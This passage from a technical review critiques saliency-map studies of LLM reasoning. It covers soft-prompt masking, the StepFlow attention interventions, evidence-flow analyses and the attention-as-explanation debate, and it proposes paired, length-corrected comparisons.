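The abstract claims "consistent improvement", but on GSM8K with LLaMA-2, the majority vote got 32.78%, just below the 32.90% of one fixed prompt. The difference is one or two questions, too small to show that voting hurts accuracy, but the result isn't an improvement. On SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems, the accuracy of sequential substitution with LLaMA-3-8B is 75.33% in the main results but 77.33% in another table. This two-point gap is larger than the gain on GSM8K, and it isn't obvious which figure is correct.

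### Limitations, code and replication

The main limitation Yuan and colleagues acknowledge is that irregular answers are hard to locate, and the Causal Judgement figures suggest this problem could be large on some datasets. Shaotian Yan, who also worked on the 2024 study, is the first author of a later paper on a second limitation. Yan and colleagues argue that reading saliency at a single step of the output may miss information.

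The 2024 study seems to have no public code, and no one seems to have independently repeated its main comparison. This matters more than it would for a simple accuracy test, because the saliency maps depend on the target loss, which the study doesn't fully specify. Peer review at NeurIPS is some reassurance about the study's general quality, but reviewers don't normally rerun experiments.

The closest independent support comes from *METER*, which shares no authors with the 2024 study. *METER* found less saliency from the question to the chosen option in incorrect predictions than in correct ones. This agrees with the general idea that a model needs to draw on the question when it answers. However, the test used multiple-choice questions, had no rationale span and reported shares instead of absolute flows.

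*How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) also compares correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems, but it uses raw attention to examine how answer tokens attend to the reasoning before them. In correct solutions, the focus of attention moved forward through the reasoning as the model wrote its answer, and it tended to fall on tokens with important content. This pattern appeared in the combined attention maps of 100 correct solutions, and human annotators examined 50 correct and 50 incorrect ones. The study supports the idea that attention differs between right and wrong answers, but it can't confirm the 2024 result because it doesn't measure the flow from question to prompt or from prompt to rationale.

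Xu and colleagues have released code for their own method. They compared correct and incorrect outputs for identical inputs, which removes differences in question difficulty and is a clear improvement on comparing unmatched groups. But their study isn't independent of the 2024 one, and it has no prompt span to compare.

### A fairer comparison

A better test of the 2024 result would compare a good and a bad run on the same question. The researcher would run every question under two prompts and keep those for which exactly one prompt leads to the right answer. Question length and difficulty would then be the same for both runs in each pair.

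The prompts themselves still differ. Suppose that A always produces a flow 1 unit higher than B, whether the answer is right or wrong. If A is the successful prompt in 70 of 100 pairs, the good run has a flow 1 unit higher in 70 pairs and 1 unit lower in 30. The average difference is +0.4, although flow has nothing to do with success on any particular question. To correct for this, the researcher can compute the average difference separately for the two kinds of pair and then give them equal weight:

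$$D=\tfrac12\left(\bar D_A+\bar D_B\right).$$

Here $\bar D_A$ is the mean flow of the good runs minus the mean flow of the bad runs in the pairs where A succeeds, and $\bar D_B$ is the same difference for the pairs where B succeeds. In the example, these are +1 and −1, so $D$ is zero, as it should be.

#### One prompt, several samples

An alternative is to sample several outputs from one prompt, as Xu and colleagues did with their models. This keeps both the question and the prompt the same. Because the prompt comes before the rationale, the causal mask prevents the rationale from affecting it. In every sample, the prompt's tokens therefore have the same attention weights and take the same information from the question, so a difference in question-to-prompt flow between samples cannot reflect a difference in either.

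If the question-to-prompt score is still higher in good samples, the entire difference comes from the gradient. That would mean the answer was more sensitive to the information in the prompt, perhaps because the rationale used more of it, and not that the prompt had collected more. According to the two-stage account, a good prompt takes in more from the question, and only a comparison between different prompts can test this claim. Running both designs would show whether good runs differ in what the prompt collects or in how the model later uses it.

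#### Length and confidence

Pairing by question doesn't make the rationales equally long or the answers equally confident. If the loss is on the answer token, the effect of both on the question-to-rationale flow follows from a simple identity:

$$\log\frac{F_{\text{good}}}{F_{\text{bad}}}=\log\frac{B_{\text{good}}}{B_{\text{bad}}}+\log\frac{1-p_{\text{good}}}{1-p_{\text{bad}}}-\log\frac{n_{\text{good}}}{n_{\text{bad}}}.$$

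$F$ is the usual mean flow, $p$ is the probability of the answer token, and $n$ is the length of the rationale. $B$ is the total score over the block, computed with the log-odds of the answer instead of the loss. The length of the question cancels because both runs have the same question.

Suppose the good run's flow score is 1.5 times the bad run's. The answer has a probability of 0.98 in the good run and 0.96 in the bad run, and the rationales have 80 and 120 tokens respectively. The difference in confidence halves the good run's score relative to the bad run's, so correcting for it raises the ratio to 3. The shorter rationale raises the good run's mean by half, so correcting for that as well lowers the ratio to 2. In this case, the original comparison understated the difference, but other values could produce a difference where none exists.

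For question-to-prompt flow, $n$ is the prompt length instead. For prompt-to-rationale flow, it is the prompt length times the rationale length. A researcher can also look only at pairs with similar lengths and probabilities, which avoids relying on the formula but leaves fewer pairs.

Results are worth reporting both with and without these corrections. A model that loses track of the question may write a longer rationale as a result, and correcting for length would then also remove part of the failure under study. If the gap disappears after the correction, the flow may still be a symptom of bad reasoning, but it adds no information beyond the rationale's length.

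#### A score for the comparison

The proportion of pairs in which the good run has the higher flow shows how well flow distinguishes individual runs, which a gap between two averages doesn't. Chance gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. For unpaired runs, the corresponding measure is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen good run has higher flow than a randomly chosen bad one.

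Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty in either measure. If the good run has the higher flow in 30 of 50 pairs, or 60%, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 72%. With 240 of 400 pairs, the interval narrows to between 55% and 65%. For an unpaired comparison of 50 good and 50 bad runs, as in the 2024 study, an area of 0.60 would have an interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.71, so a modest relationship would be hard to distinguish from chance.

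Getting enough pairs shouldn't be difficult. If two prompts disagree in correctness on 15% of questions, the GSM8K test set gives about 200 pairs and the training set more than 1,000. Using more than two prompts gives several pairs per question, but these aren't independent, so the researcher should compute the interval by resampling whole questions, keeping each question's pairs together.

The flow should also be compared with simpler measures on the same pairs. If choosing the shorter rationale finds the good run in 65% of pairs, and choosing the higher flow also finds it in 65%, the gradients may have added nothing. A fair test would fit one classifier on length and answer probability and another on these plus the three flows, then compare them on held-out questions. The weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ should be chosen using only the questions used to fit the classifiers.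 Setting each weight to zero in turn would show whether the question-to-rationale flow contributes as much as the abstract of the 2024 study suggests.

#### Choosing a prompt before the answer

None of this would show that saliency can pick a prompt before the model begins to reason, but a small change to the method would test this. The researcher could feed in only the question and the prompt, take the loss on the model's most probable first token of the rationale, and measure the question-to-prompt flow. This needs one short forward and backward pass for each of the nine prompts and no finished answer. The model would then write a rationale only for the prompt with the highest flow, and the researcher could compare that prompt's accuracy with the accuracy of a randomly chosen prompt and of the prompt that did best on separate training questions. This version may well fail, because the first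 token of a rationale often has more to do with wording than with the problem.

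## Trained prompts and long reasoning traces

In the 2024 study, the prompt was a short sentence after the question, and the rationale was short enough to map token by token. Fan and colleagues replaced the prompt sentence with trained vectors, and Xu and colleagues mapped rationales of thousands of tokens. Both groups then altered the model's processing to correct faults they had identified from their maps, and accuracy rose. Whether the rise in accuracy supports the maps depends on what the alterations did.

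### Soft prompts in right and wrong runs

Prompt tuning trains the vectors of a soft prompt while the model's parameters stay fixed. Fan and colleagues put 100 such vectors before the question and tested LLaMA-2-13B, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B on GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) and AQuA (algebra questions with five options).

The flows from the soft prompt to the question and to the rationale both peaked between layers 2 and 10. In some runs, a single soft token supplied much of the flow, which appears as one bright column in the saliency matrix. Fan and colleagues call this accumulation. Their test requires a token to supply more than ten times the average flow, which for a prompt of 100 vectors is about a tenth of the flow from the whole prompt. The test doesn't work for short prompts. With ten vectors, even a token that supplied all the flow would only equal ten times the average.

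In a random sample of 100 runs, accumulation in the shallow layers tended to occur with a strong flow from the soft prompt to the second half of the rationale in the last layer. Fan and colleagues then compared 50 correct runs with 50 incorrect ones and found that this flow was stronger on average in the incorrect runs. They think a soft prompt can help a model understand the question and start reasoning, but the later steps should draw on the question and the earlier steps instead.

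The analysis uses the last layer, so the target loss presumably covers all the rationale's tokens. A loss on the answer token alone would produce no flow to either half of the rationale in that layer. If the loss does cover all the tokens, each row's scores grow with the model's uncertainty about the next token. For example, if the model gives its next tokens a probability of 0.95 in the first half and 0.80 in the second, the scores in the second half are four times as high for the same use of the soft prompt. A rationale that is going wrong may well contain more uncertain tokens. Dividing each row by its total would show whether the late flow is still stronger in wrong runs.

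### Deciding when to mask a soft token

Fan and colleagues turned the pattern into a method called Dynamic Prompt Corruption:

1. The model writes a full rationale with the soft prompt intact.
2. The program measures the last-layer flow from the soft prompt to each rationale token, and takes the average for the first half as a baseline.
3. It counts the share of tokens in the second half that exceed the baseline. If the share is above a threshold, it treats the run as probably wrong. This is the trigger.
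4. It finds the soft token with the largest total flow in the shallow layers and masks its vector. It also removes the smallest 10% of the values in the other vectors.
5. The model answers again with the altered prompt.

In the pencil problem, the second half of the rationale might be its last eight tokens. If six of them exceed the baseline, the share is 75%, which would trigger a second attempt if the threshold were 60%.

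| Model | Method | GSM8K | MATH | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | Untuned | 29.5% | 2.0% | 21.0% |
| | Prompt tuning | 38.1% | 7.6% | 22.4% |
| | Dynamic Prompt Corruption | 41.9% | 9.2% | 31.1% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Untuned | 64.9% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| | Prompt tuning | 65.5% | 33.7% | 38.5% |
| | Dynamic Prompt Corruption | 67.6% | 36.3% | 42.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Untuned | 37.9% | 5.1% | 26.0% |
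| | Prompt tuning | 49.5% | 15.0% | 28.7% |
| | Dynamic Prompt Corruption | 51.1% | 16.4% | 31.9% |

Compared with prompt tuning, the gains range from 1.4 to 8.7 points and average 3.2. The abstract gives a range of 4 to 8, but seven of the nine gains are below 4. The largest gain is on AQuA with LLaMA-2, where prompt tuning's accuracy is barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Compared with the untuned model, the gains range from 2.7 to 13.2 points, but in six of the nine cases most of the gain comes from prompt tuning.

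The control experiments all used LLaMA-3-8B. Masking in every run, without the trigger, gave accuracies of 65.8% on GSM8K, 34.2% on MATH and 39.9% on AQuA. The trigger added 1.8 to 2.6 points, which suggests that the late flow helps identify runs that are going wrong. Masking a random soft token, instead of the one with the most flow, reduced accuracy on GSM8K to 51.3%, about 14 points below prompt tuning, but gave 39.3% on AQuA, slightly above prompt tuning.

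The drop on GSM8K shows that the choice of token matters there. Masking a random token hurt performance far more than masking the token with the highest saliency score. This is puzzling because a random token usually has a low score, so masking it should change little. Perhaps low-scoring tokens affect the output in ways that the scores don't measure.

Another useful control would be to answer the flagged questions again without any soft prompt. The untuned LLaMA-3-8B is almost as accurate on GSM8K as the tuned version, and the two probably fail on partly different questions. If the trigger is good at finding wrong runs, any reasonable second attempt could raise accuracy, whether or not one soft token caused the error.

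### From tokens to steps

In a trace of 20,000 tokens, each head's attention matrix has about 200 million permitted cells. Xu and colleagues' Step-Saliency method reduces this to a much smaller table of steps. It scores each row with the loss on that row's next token, normalises the rows and averages the results over every pair of steps. It splits the thinking into steps mainly at line breaks and the ends of sentences, which typically gives 50 to 200 steps. In a manual check of 100 traces, it identified 99% of the boundaries correctly.

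Xu and colleagues then compared correct and incorrect traces for the same inputs. In shallow layers, tokens in incorrect traces drew mostly on the current step and its neighbours, and little on the question or early steps. They call this Shallow Lock-in. In deeper layers, saliency on the thinking segment fell in both groups, but faster in incorrect traces, where the final summary drew mainly on itself and the last few steps. They call this Deep Decay.

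Differences in length could produce part of both patterns. Suppose half of each token's row total falls within its own step. The mean score within a step is then 0.05 for a 10-token step and 0.01 for a 50-token one. A wrong trace full of short steps such as "Wait, let me check that." would appear more locked in, even if the share within each step were the same. If 40% of each summary token's total falls on the thinking segment, the mean per cell is a third as large for 15,000 thinking tokens as for 5,000. Reporting the total share within a token's own step, and the total share on the thinking segment, would avoid both problems.

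### A floor under attention to the question

Xu and colleagues designed StepFlow, which makes two changes to the model's processing without requiring gradients. The first, Odds-Equal Bridge, acts in the bottom quarter of the layers and sets a minimum for each head's attention to earlier context.

While the model is thinking, the program adds up a head's attention weights over three groups: the question, the thinking so far, and everything else. If the question's total is below the floor

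$$\tau=\min\left(\sqrt{\frac{n_Q}{n_Q+n_T}},\;0.15\right),$$

the program raises it to $\tau$ and takes the difference from the thinking tokens. Here $n_Q$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of question and thinking tokens. During the summary, the thinking segment is the protected group, and the difference comes from the summary tokens.

For example, suppose a question has 100 tokens and the thinking has 1,900. The square root is 0.22, so the cap applies and the floor is 0.15. Suppose a head gives 0.05 of its attention to the question, 0.90 to the thinking and 0.05 to other tokens. The program multiplies every question weight by 3 and every thinking weight by 0.89, which changes the totals to 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05. It does this by adding 1.10 to the question tokens' raw scores and subtracting 0.12 from the thinking tokens' raw scores before the softmax. The weights within each group keep their proportions.

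While the model is thinking, the cap matters only early in a long trace. With a 100-token question, the square root falls below 0.15 after about 4,400 thinking tokens and reaches 0.07 at 20,000. After 10,000 tokens, every cap between 0.1 and 0.5 gives the same floor, which may partly explain why accuracy hardly changed when Xu and colleagues varied the cap over that range. During the summary, the protected group is the long thinking segment, so the square root is close to 1 and the cap sets the floor.

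Heads that give most of their attention to tokens outside the question and the thinking need a special rule. If a head puts 0.90 of its attention on a marker at the start of the text, only 0.10 is left for the question and the thinking, which is less than the floor. The formula would then give the thinking tokens a total weight of −0.05.

A more important problem is that the floor can correct a lack of attention to the question but not to earlier reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe the change as preserving attention to both, but the groups in their appendix put all the thinking tokens in one group. If 0.70 of the example head's attention goes to the current step and 0.20 to earlier steps, these become 0.62 and 0.18. The question gains at the expense of both, and the balance between them stays the same.

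### Carrying one step into the next

The second change, Step Momentum Injection, acts in the top quarter of the layers. At the first token of each new thinking step, the program averages the attention value vectors over the previous step, scales the average by 0.06 and adds it to the residual stream. The printed formula omits the output matrix that value vectors normally pass through before they enter the residual stream, so the addition isn't equivalent to more attention to the previous step.

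This change also matches the diagnosis only loosely. Deep Decay mainly concerns the summary, but the injection happens only between thinking steps, so it can affect the summary only indirectly. It also carries over just one step at a time, although the maps suggested that incorrect summaries already relied too heavily on the last few steps.

Both changes act on attention weights and hidden states, not on saliency. On the AIME25 problems that the models had got wrong, StepFlow raised the saliency from the question to the thinking in shallow layers. This is weak confirmation because the attention weight is a factor in the saliency score, so tripling a weight also triples the score unless the gradient changes.

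### What happened to accuracy

Xu and colleagues tested StepFlow in six model settings on six benchmarks, and it improved on the unmodified model in all 36 cases. The largest gain was on the 2025 AIME competition, where DeepSeek's R1-Distill-32B rose from 54.9% to 66.7%. The same model gained only 1.9 points on the 2024 AIME. Instructing the model to understand the problem and make a plan, without changing its internals, raised its 2025 score to 59.5%. StepFlow made generation about 31% to 39% slower per token on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

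An ablation, which tests each part of a method separately, found that both changes helped gpt-oss-20b at its medium reasoning setting:

| Setting | AIME25 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 62.0% | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| Attention floor only | 64.5% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| Step injection only | 64.0% | 67.2% | 75.0% |
| Both | 69.2% | 70.3% | 79.5% |

Xu and colleagues report that the two changes produce different patterns of gains, and they take this as evidence that each change repairs a specific fault. However, the gains from the two changes applied separately differ by only half a point on each benchmark, which is too little to show different patterns.

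#### Layers and step boundaries

The layer test varied how many layers the floor and the injection covered. With R1-Distill-32B on AIME25, applying the floor to the bottom quarter of the layers and the injection to the top quarter gave 66.7%. Using a third of the layers at each end gave 64.0%, and using half gave 62.3%. The order was the same for the other two models and on GPQA-Diamond.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the changes work best in the layers that the maps predicted, but they varied only the number of layers changed, not their position. Any intervention that does harm when applied too widely could give the same results. Applying the floor to a quarter of the model's layers, taken from the middle, or swapping the positions of the two changes would test the prediction properly.

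An experiment with false step boundaries is more convincing, although Xu and colleagues present it as a test of robustness. On GPQA-Diamond, placing the boundaries at random reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 70.3% to 66.8%, almost exactly its accuracy with the attention floor alone. The injection depends on step boundaries and the floor doesn't, so the injection's benefit seems to require real steps. Xu and colleagues write that such disturbances lower accuracy by at most 2.0 points, but their table shows losses of up to 3.8.

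#### The uncertainty estimates

Xu and colleagues give 95% intervals for gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on AIME25 of 58.0% to 66.0% without StepFlow and 65.2% to 73.2% with it. They say they resampled problems to get these intervals, but the intervals look too narrow for that method. AIME25 has 30 problems, and each model answered each one 16 times. If all 480 answers were independent, the interval would extend about 4.3 points either side, slightly more than the published 4.0. Answers to the same problem aren't independent, because some problems are much harder than others. If accuracy varied between problems with a standard deviation of 35 points, the interval would extend about 12.5 points either side.

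The uncertainty in the gain itself depends on how much the change in accuracy varies from problem to problem. If the standard deviation of that change were 25 points, the 95% interval for R1-Distill-32B's gain of 11.8 points would run from about 3 to 21. StepFlow would still have helped, but the size of the benefit would be very uncertain.

The comparison with voting also has a problem. According to the paper, a vote over two sampled answers raised R1-Distill-32B's average on the two AIME tests from 63.8% to 66.5%. Two answers can't form a majority when they disagree, and picking one at random gives the same expected accuracy as a single answer. The gain must therefore come from chance or from some other way of breaking ties.

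### The 60 corrected problems

To find out which errors StepFlow fixes, Xu and colleagues classified the cases where the original model failed and StepFlow succeeded. They report 60 such AIME problems, but the 2024 and 2025 tests have only 60 problems in total, including many that the models already solved. The published percentages for R1-Distill-32B are 38%, 34%, 18% and 10%, but no whole number out of 60 rounds to 34%. All the percentages for both models fit counts out of 50, so the researchers may have classified 50 sampled answers for each model.

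In 72% of the cases, the original error was a lost intermediate result or a forgotten premise. Conceptual errors made up 10% for one model and 14% for the other. Xu and colleagues conclude that StepFlow corrects failures to carry information forward at five to seven times the rate of conceptual errors, but that ratio compares counts of corrected errors. Comparing rates would also require the number of errors of each kind before the intervention, which is missing. If each kind made up the same share of the original errors as of the corrected ones, StepFlow would have corrected both kinds at the same rate.

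The published example from GPQA-Diamond is also doubtful. The StepFlow trace calculates a temperature ratio of 0.833 and then chooses option B, which is 0.75, although option C is 0.83. The paper marks B as correct. The original model's trace reaches an expression with the same value, so the example doesn't show that StepFlow repaired the reasoning.

Xu and colleagues themselves describe the causal link between the saliency patterns and the gains as "suggestive rather than formally proved".

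### Shuffled premises and overlooked evidence

Other studies have used saliency maps to explain errors in logic and reading. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Concise and Organized Perception Facilitates Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied puzzles that require a chain of deductions from stated premises. They averaged saliency separately over the first five and last five layers of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. In the first five layers, the premise that starts the correct proof had the highest saliency for the first reasoning step in 65% of samples when the premises were in order, but in only 18% when they were shuffled. In the last five layers, shuffling reduced the share from 36% to 27%.

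Shuffling also changes the position of the key premise, which presumably comes first in the ordered version. A model that always gives the most weight to the first premise would therefore produce similar results. When irrelevant premises were added, the key premise's average score in the first five layers fell from 0.34 to 0.08. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because the scores are shares of a fixed total that is now divided among more premises.

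Liu and colleagues also suggest that models focus too much on the previous steps. But the flow from the previous two steps was about as high for ordered premises (0.72 in the first five layers) as for shuffled ones (0.73), so this focus can't by itself explain why shuffling causes errors.

Their remedy works entirely through text. Before reasoning, the model links related premises, discards irrelevant ones and puts the rest in order. On the hardest puzzles, this raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 53.5% to 88.7% and GPT-4o's from 77.3% to 96.5%. Both models are closed, so Liu and colleagues couldn't map the information flow inside them. They also cite earlier experiments in which disorder and irrelevant text reduced accuracy, and those results alone would have been enough to suggest the remedy.

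*METER* applies the method to multiple-choice questions about causes in a passage. Annotators marked the evidence needed for 500 questions, so the analysis can measure flow to the chosen option separately for the evidence and the rest of the passage. When Qwen3-4B had to identify a stated cause or effect, evidence accounted for 16.9% of the layer-averaged saliency in correct answers and 12.5% in incorrect ones. For questions about hypothetical changes to past events, the figures were 11.0% and 9.9%. Correct answers to the hypothetical questions had a lower evidence share than incorrect answers to the simpler ones, so no single threshold could separate correct from incorrect answers across tasks.

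The researchers then repeated the evidence marked by annotators in the prompt. The evidence-to-option share rose in all nine combinations of model and question type, and accuracy rose by 0.4 to 2.6 points. However, the annotators had effectively told the model which sentences mattered, which could improve its answers even if the saliency map were wrong. Repeating the evidence also led to more errors in which the model confused cause and effect. For Qwen3-4B, these errors rose from 22 to 35 on questions about new interventions.

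### From an accuracy gain to a map

An accuracy gain shows that a change helped on the problems tested. How strongly it supports the map behind the change depends on how much less likely the gain would have been if the map were wrong. Suppose a map has a 50% chance of being right, and a correct map would lead to a successful intervention 80% of the time. A wrong map might still lead to one 60% of the time, because researchers can try several designs and settings and report the best. A gain would then raise the probability that the map is right from 50% to only 57%. If a wrong map would lead to success only 20% of the time, the same gain would raise it to 80%.

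Controls matter because they make it less likely that a method succeeds even though its map is wrong. Fan and colleagues' random masking and Xu and colleagues' random boundaries both do this to some extent. The first supports the narrow claim that the choice of soft token matters, and the second supports the narrow claim that the injection depends on real steps, but neither confirms the whole account of how reasoning fails.

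A failed intervention also does not necessarily mean the map was wrong. The map may correctly identify a weak connection while the attempted repair disturbs something else. The repair can also fail because the connection it strengthens carries incorrect information. Xu and colleagues describe a case in which the model dropped an absolute value early on, and StepFlow then preserved the mistake more reliably.

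A map can be useful without explaining reasoning. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* presents a method that uses attention to decide which tokens deserve credit when a model is trained by reinforcement learning. Its stated aim is to extract useful signals from attention, without claiming that attention fully explains reasoning, so better training results are enough to justify the method.

A more direct way to test a claim about why a model fails is to check whether the repair works best on the runs where the map shows the fault. Xu and colleagues could rank the original incorrect traces by Shallow Lock-in and apply only the attention floor. If the floor corrected 30% of the most locked-in traces and 10% of the least locked-in, the map would show something relevant to the repair, provided the two groups were similar in difficulty and length. If it corrected 20% of each group, the floor would still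 be useful, but Shallow Lock-in would not explain why.

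## What a score between two positions leaves out

Even an accurate saliency map contains only scores for pairs of positions, but researchers use it to draw conclusions about meaning. Yuan and colleagues describe their two stages as a transfer of "semantic information" and compare them with the way people understand a question before solving it. This account depends on several inferences from the scores, each of which could be wrong.

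### Attention and use

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, questioned whether a model uses the words it attends to. They studied classifiers and question-answering models with a single attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but a very different set of weights, concentrated on words such as "was", gave the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

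They also compared attention with the gradient of the prediction with respect to each word. For a BiLSTM, the average agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For a simpler model, where each position held only its own word, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Agreement was probably lower for the BiLSTM because it mixes neighbouring words into every position, so attention to "was" can also bring in information from "waste".

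Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a model computes its attention weights using parameters trained together with the rest of the model, so weights chosen by hand for one review don't describe any real model. They also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only possible one. On two news datasets, making all the attention weights equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by less than 0.01. The model didn't need attention on those datasets, so finding alternative weights there doesn't show that attention fails as an explanation.

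Wiegreffe and Pinter's most useful test gave the trained attention weights to a simpler network that saw each word without its context. When finding diabetes diagnoses in hospital records, this network scored 0.75 with the trained weights, 0.40 with equal weights and 0.50 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The trained weights therefore contain information about which words matter. The result was less clear for anaemia, where the alternative weights did just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that attention weights agree only weakly with gradients, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

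*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would use attention to find important words when saliency methods exist. There is little reason to if the goal is a list of important inputs. But ordinary input saliency doesn't show which later position used a word, or in which layer, so researchers combine attention with gradients.

#### What the gradient repairs

Multiplying by the gradient fixes the simplest failure, in which a head attends to a token whose content has no effect on the loss, but it doesn't make the explanation unique. Suppose two positions hold the same value vector and both have a gradient of −0.5. With weights of 0.7 and 0.1, their scores are 0.35 and 0.05. Swapping the weights swaps the scores but leaves the head's output unchanged.

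This swap doesn't change the span flow if both positions are in the question. If one is in the question and the other in the prompt, some of the question-to-rationale flow becomes prompt-to-rationale flow, even though the model's answer stays the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument is a partial defence, because the map still describes the weights the trained model used, but it doesn't show that the model needed that route.

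#### The size of the value vector

Instead of using gradients, one can measure the length of the vector that each token contributes. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) multiplied each attention weight by the length of the transformed value vector $v_jW_O$. In BERT, separator tokens and punctuation received large weights but contributed little, because their value vectors were short. For separators, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. Common words also had shorter vectors, although attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency.

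This measure is closely related to the saliency score. If $u$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output and $\theta$ is the angle between $u$ and the contributed vector, then

$$|a_jg_j|=\lVert a_jv_jW_O\rVert\;\lVert u\rVert\;|\cos\theta| .$$

When $u$ has length 1, a contribution of length 2 whose cosine with $u$ is 0.05 scores 0.1, while one of length 0.5 with a cosine of 0.8 scores 0.4. The larger contribution scores lower because little of it lies in the direction that affects the answer. Plotting the length alongside the score would distinguish a connection that moves almost nothing from one that moves a lot of information the answer doesn't depend on. Adding a constant to every value vector changes both measures, so using the length doesn't avoid that problem.

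Raw attention can be nearly the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions not to use a particular word. When a model wrote the word anyway, its attention to that word in the instruction averaged 0.011, compared with 0.012 when it obeyed. Average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The study describes attention as a routing signal, not a direct measure of use. These averages could still hide a difference in one or two heads.

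### Position and content

Before the first layer, the vector for "step" in "Let's think step by step." represents only that word. After a few layers of attention, it also contains information from the question, so the label "prompt" no longer reliably describes its content.

Above the first layer of a transformer, attention goes to mixtures of words rather than to single words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how quickly this separates attention from a word's effect on the prediction. They used a small six-layer transformer with no causal mask, which predicted whether a verb would be singular or plural after text such as "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown token to see how much the prediction depended on it, then compared this with the attention the word received. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the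 first layer, 0.10 in the second and −0.11 in the third.

A strong prompt-to-rationale flow can therefore mean that the rationale depends on the instruction, the question, or both. In the earlier model with two layers and three tokens, the prompt token started at zero, so everything it passed on came from the question, but the map still showed this as flow from the prompt. Question-to-rationale flow can thus understate how much the rationale depends on the question.

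Yuan and colleagues think the prompt passes on a combination of question and instruction. The saliency map is consistent with this, but it isn't evidence that the prompt passes on anything from the question, because the score would be just as high if the prompt passed on only the instruction.

A researcher could separate the two by running the same prompt after many different questions. Let $\bar v$ be the average value vector at a given prompt position in one head. The signed product then splits into two parts, apart from its overall sign in the deletion estimate:

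$$a\,(vW_O)\cdot u \;=\; a\,(\bar vW_O)\cdot u \;+\; a\,\bigl((v-\bar v)W_O\bigr)\cdot u .$$

The $\bar v$ term is what the position contributes regardless of the question, and the $v-\bar v$ term is what depends on this particular question. If a product of 0.10 splits into 0.09 and 0.01, the rationale is mostly using the instruction, and if those values are swapped, it is mostly using something from the question. Adding a constant to every value vector doesn't change the question-dependent term. But that term includes everything that varies between questions, such as length and topic, so a high value doesn't prove that the prompt passes on the numbers in the problem.

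#### Strong connections with little content

The positions that attract the most attention may hold very little information about the text. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports an attention level of 0.991 for the strongest attention sink in Qwen-2.5-3B. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, identified the text's topic from that position with an accuracy of 0.219, no better than chance. In Mistral-7B, the position with the most information about the topic had a probe accuracy of 0.415 but an attention level of only 0.0038. These examples come from different models, but the study found the same separation between attention and content in all three models it tested.

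The content can also change while the attention weights stay the same. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines how a model reassembles words that the tokenizer has split. The researchers copied parts of the attention calculation from one run into another. Copying the value vectors at the first position accounted for almost the whole effect of one layer's attention, while copying the queries, keys or attention pattern changed almost nothing. A map of attention weights would therefore look nearly the same for both runs. A saliency map includes the value vector through the gradient, but it shows any difference in content only as a difference in strength.

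In the same study, three heads together closed 39% of the gap between the runs, while one of them alone closed 17% and the other two as a pair closed 7%. Adding separate scores for the heads can miss such joint effects.

#### Flow and information

The causal mask determines the direction of information transfer. Fan and colleagues write that the gradient "indicates the direction of information transfer", but it gives the direction in which the loss would change.

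The term "information flow" also suggests information in Shannon's sense, which differs from what a saliency score measures. Shannon's mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another across many possible cases. A saliency score measures an effect on the loss in a single run.

Suppose an attention head at the token "step" attends to the question's final full stop, where the value vector is the same for every question. If this vector makes the correct answer more probable, the connection gets a high score even though it transfers no information about which question the model received.

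Mutual information wouldn't be a better measure for comparing good and bad runs. With a fixed prompt, the vector at "step" depends only on the question, and two different questions will almost always produce slightly different vectors. An ideal observer could therefore identify the question from this vector even if the model fails to solve it. Neither mutual information nor the saliency score measures whether later layers can use the relevant content, which is what matters for reasoning.

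### Two strong links and a route between them

If question-to-prompt flow and prompt-to-rationale flow are both high, it is tempting to conclude that information travelled from the question through the prompt to the rationale. But the two averages may come from different prompt tokens. Suppose there are two prompt tokens, "step" and the full stop, with one question token and one rationale token:

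| Connection | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Question to "step" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Question to full stop | 0 | 0 |
| "step" to rationale | 0 | 0.2 |
| Full stop to rationale | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mean question-to-prompt flow | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean prompt-to-rationale flow | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In model A, the rationale reads only the full stop, which received nothing from the question. The connection from the question to "step" still has a score because the answer position reads "step" directly. In model B, a connected path runs through "step". The span flows are identical, so they can't distinguish the two models.

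Keeping the scores of individual tokens solves this case but not every case. In model B, "step" may receive the number of pencils from the question and pass on only the instruction to write in steps, because its vector can hold both and different attention heads can read different parts of it. A connected path is necessary for information to travel through the prompt, but it doesn't prove that any information did.

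#### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout follows paths by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. It averages each layer's heads into one matrix $W$ and mixes it equally with the identity matrix $I$, to represent what the residual stream carries forward at the same position:

$$A_\ell=\tfrac12W_\ell+\tfrac12I,\qquad R=A_L\cdots A_2A_1 .$$

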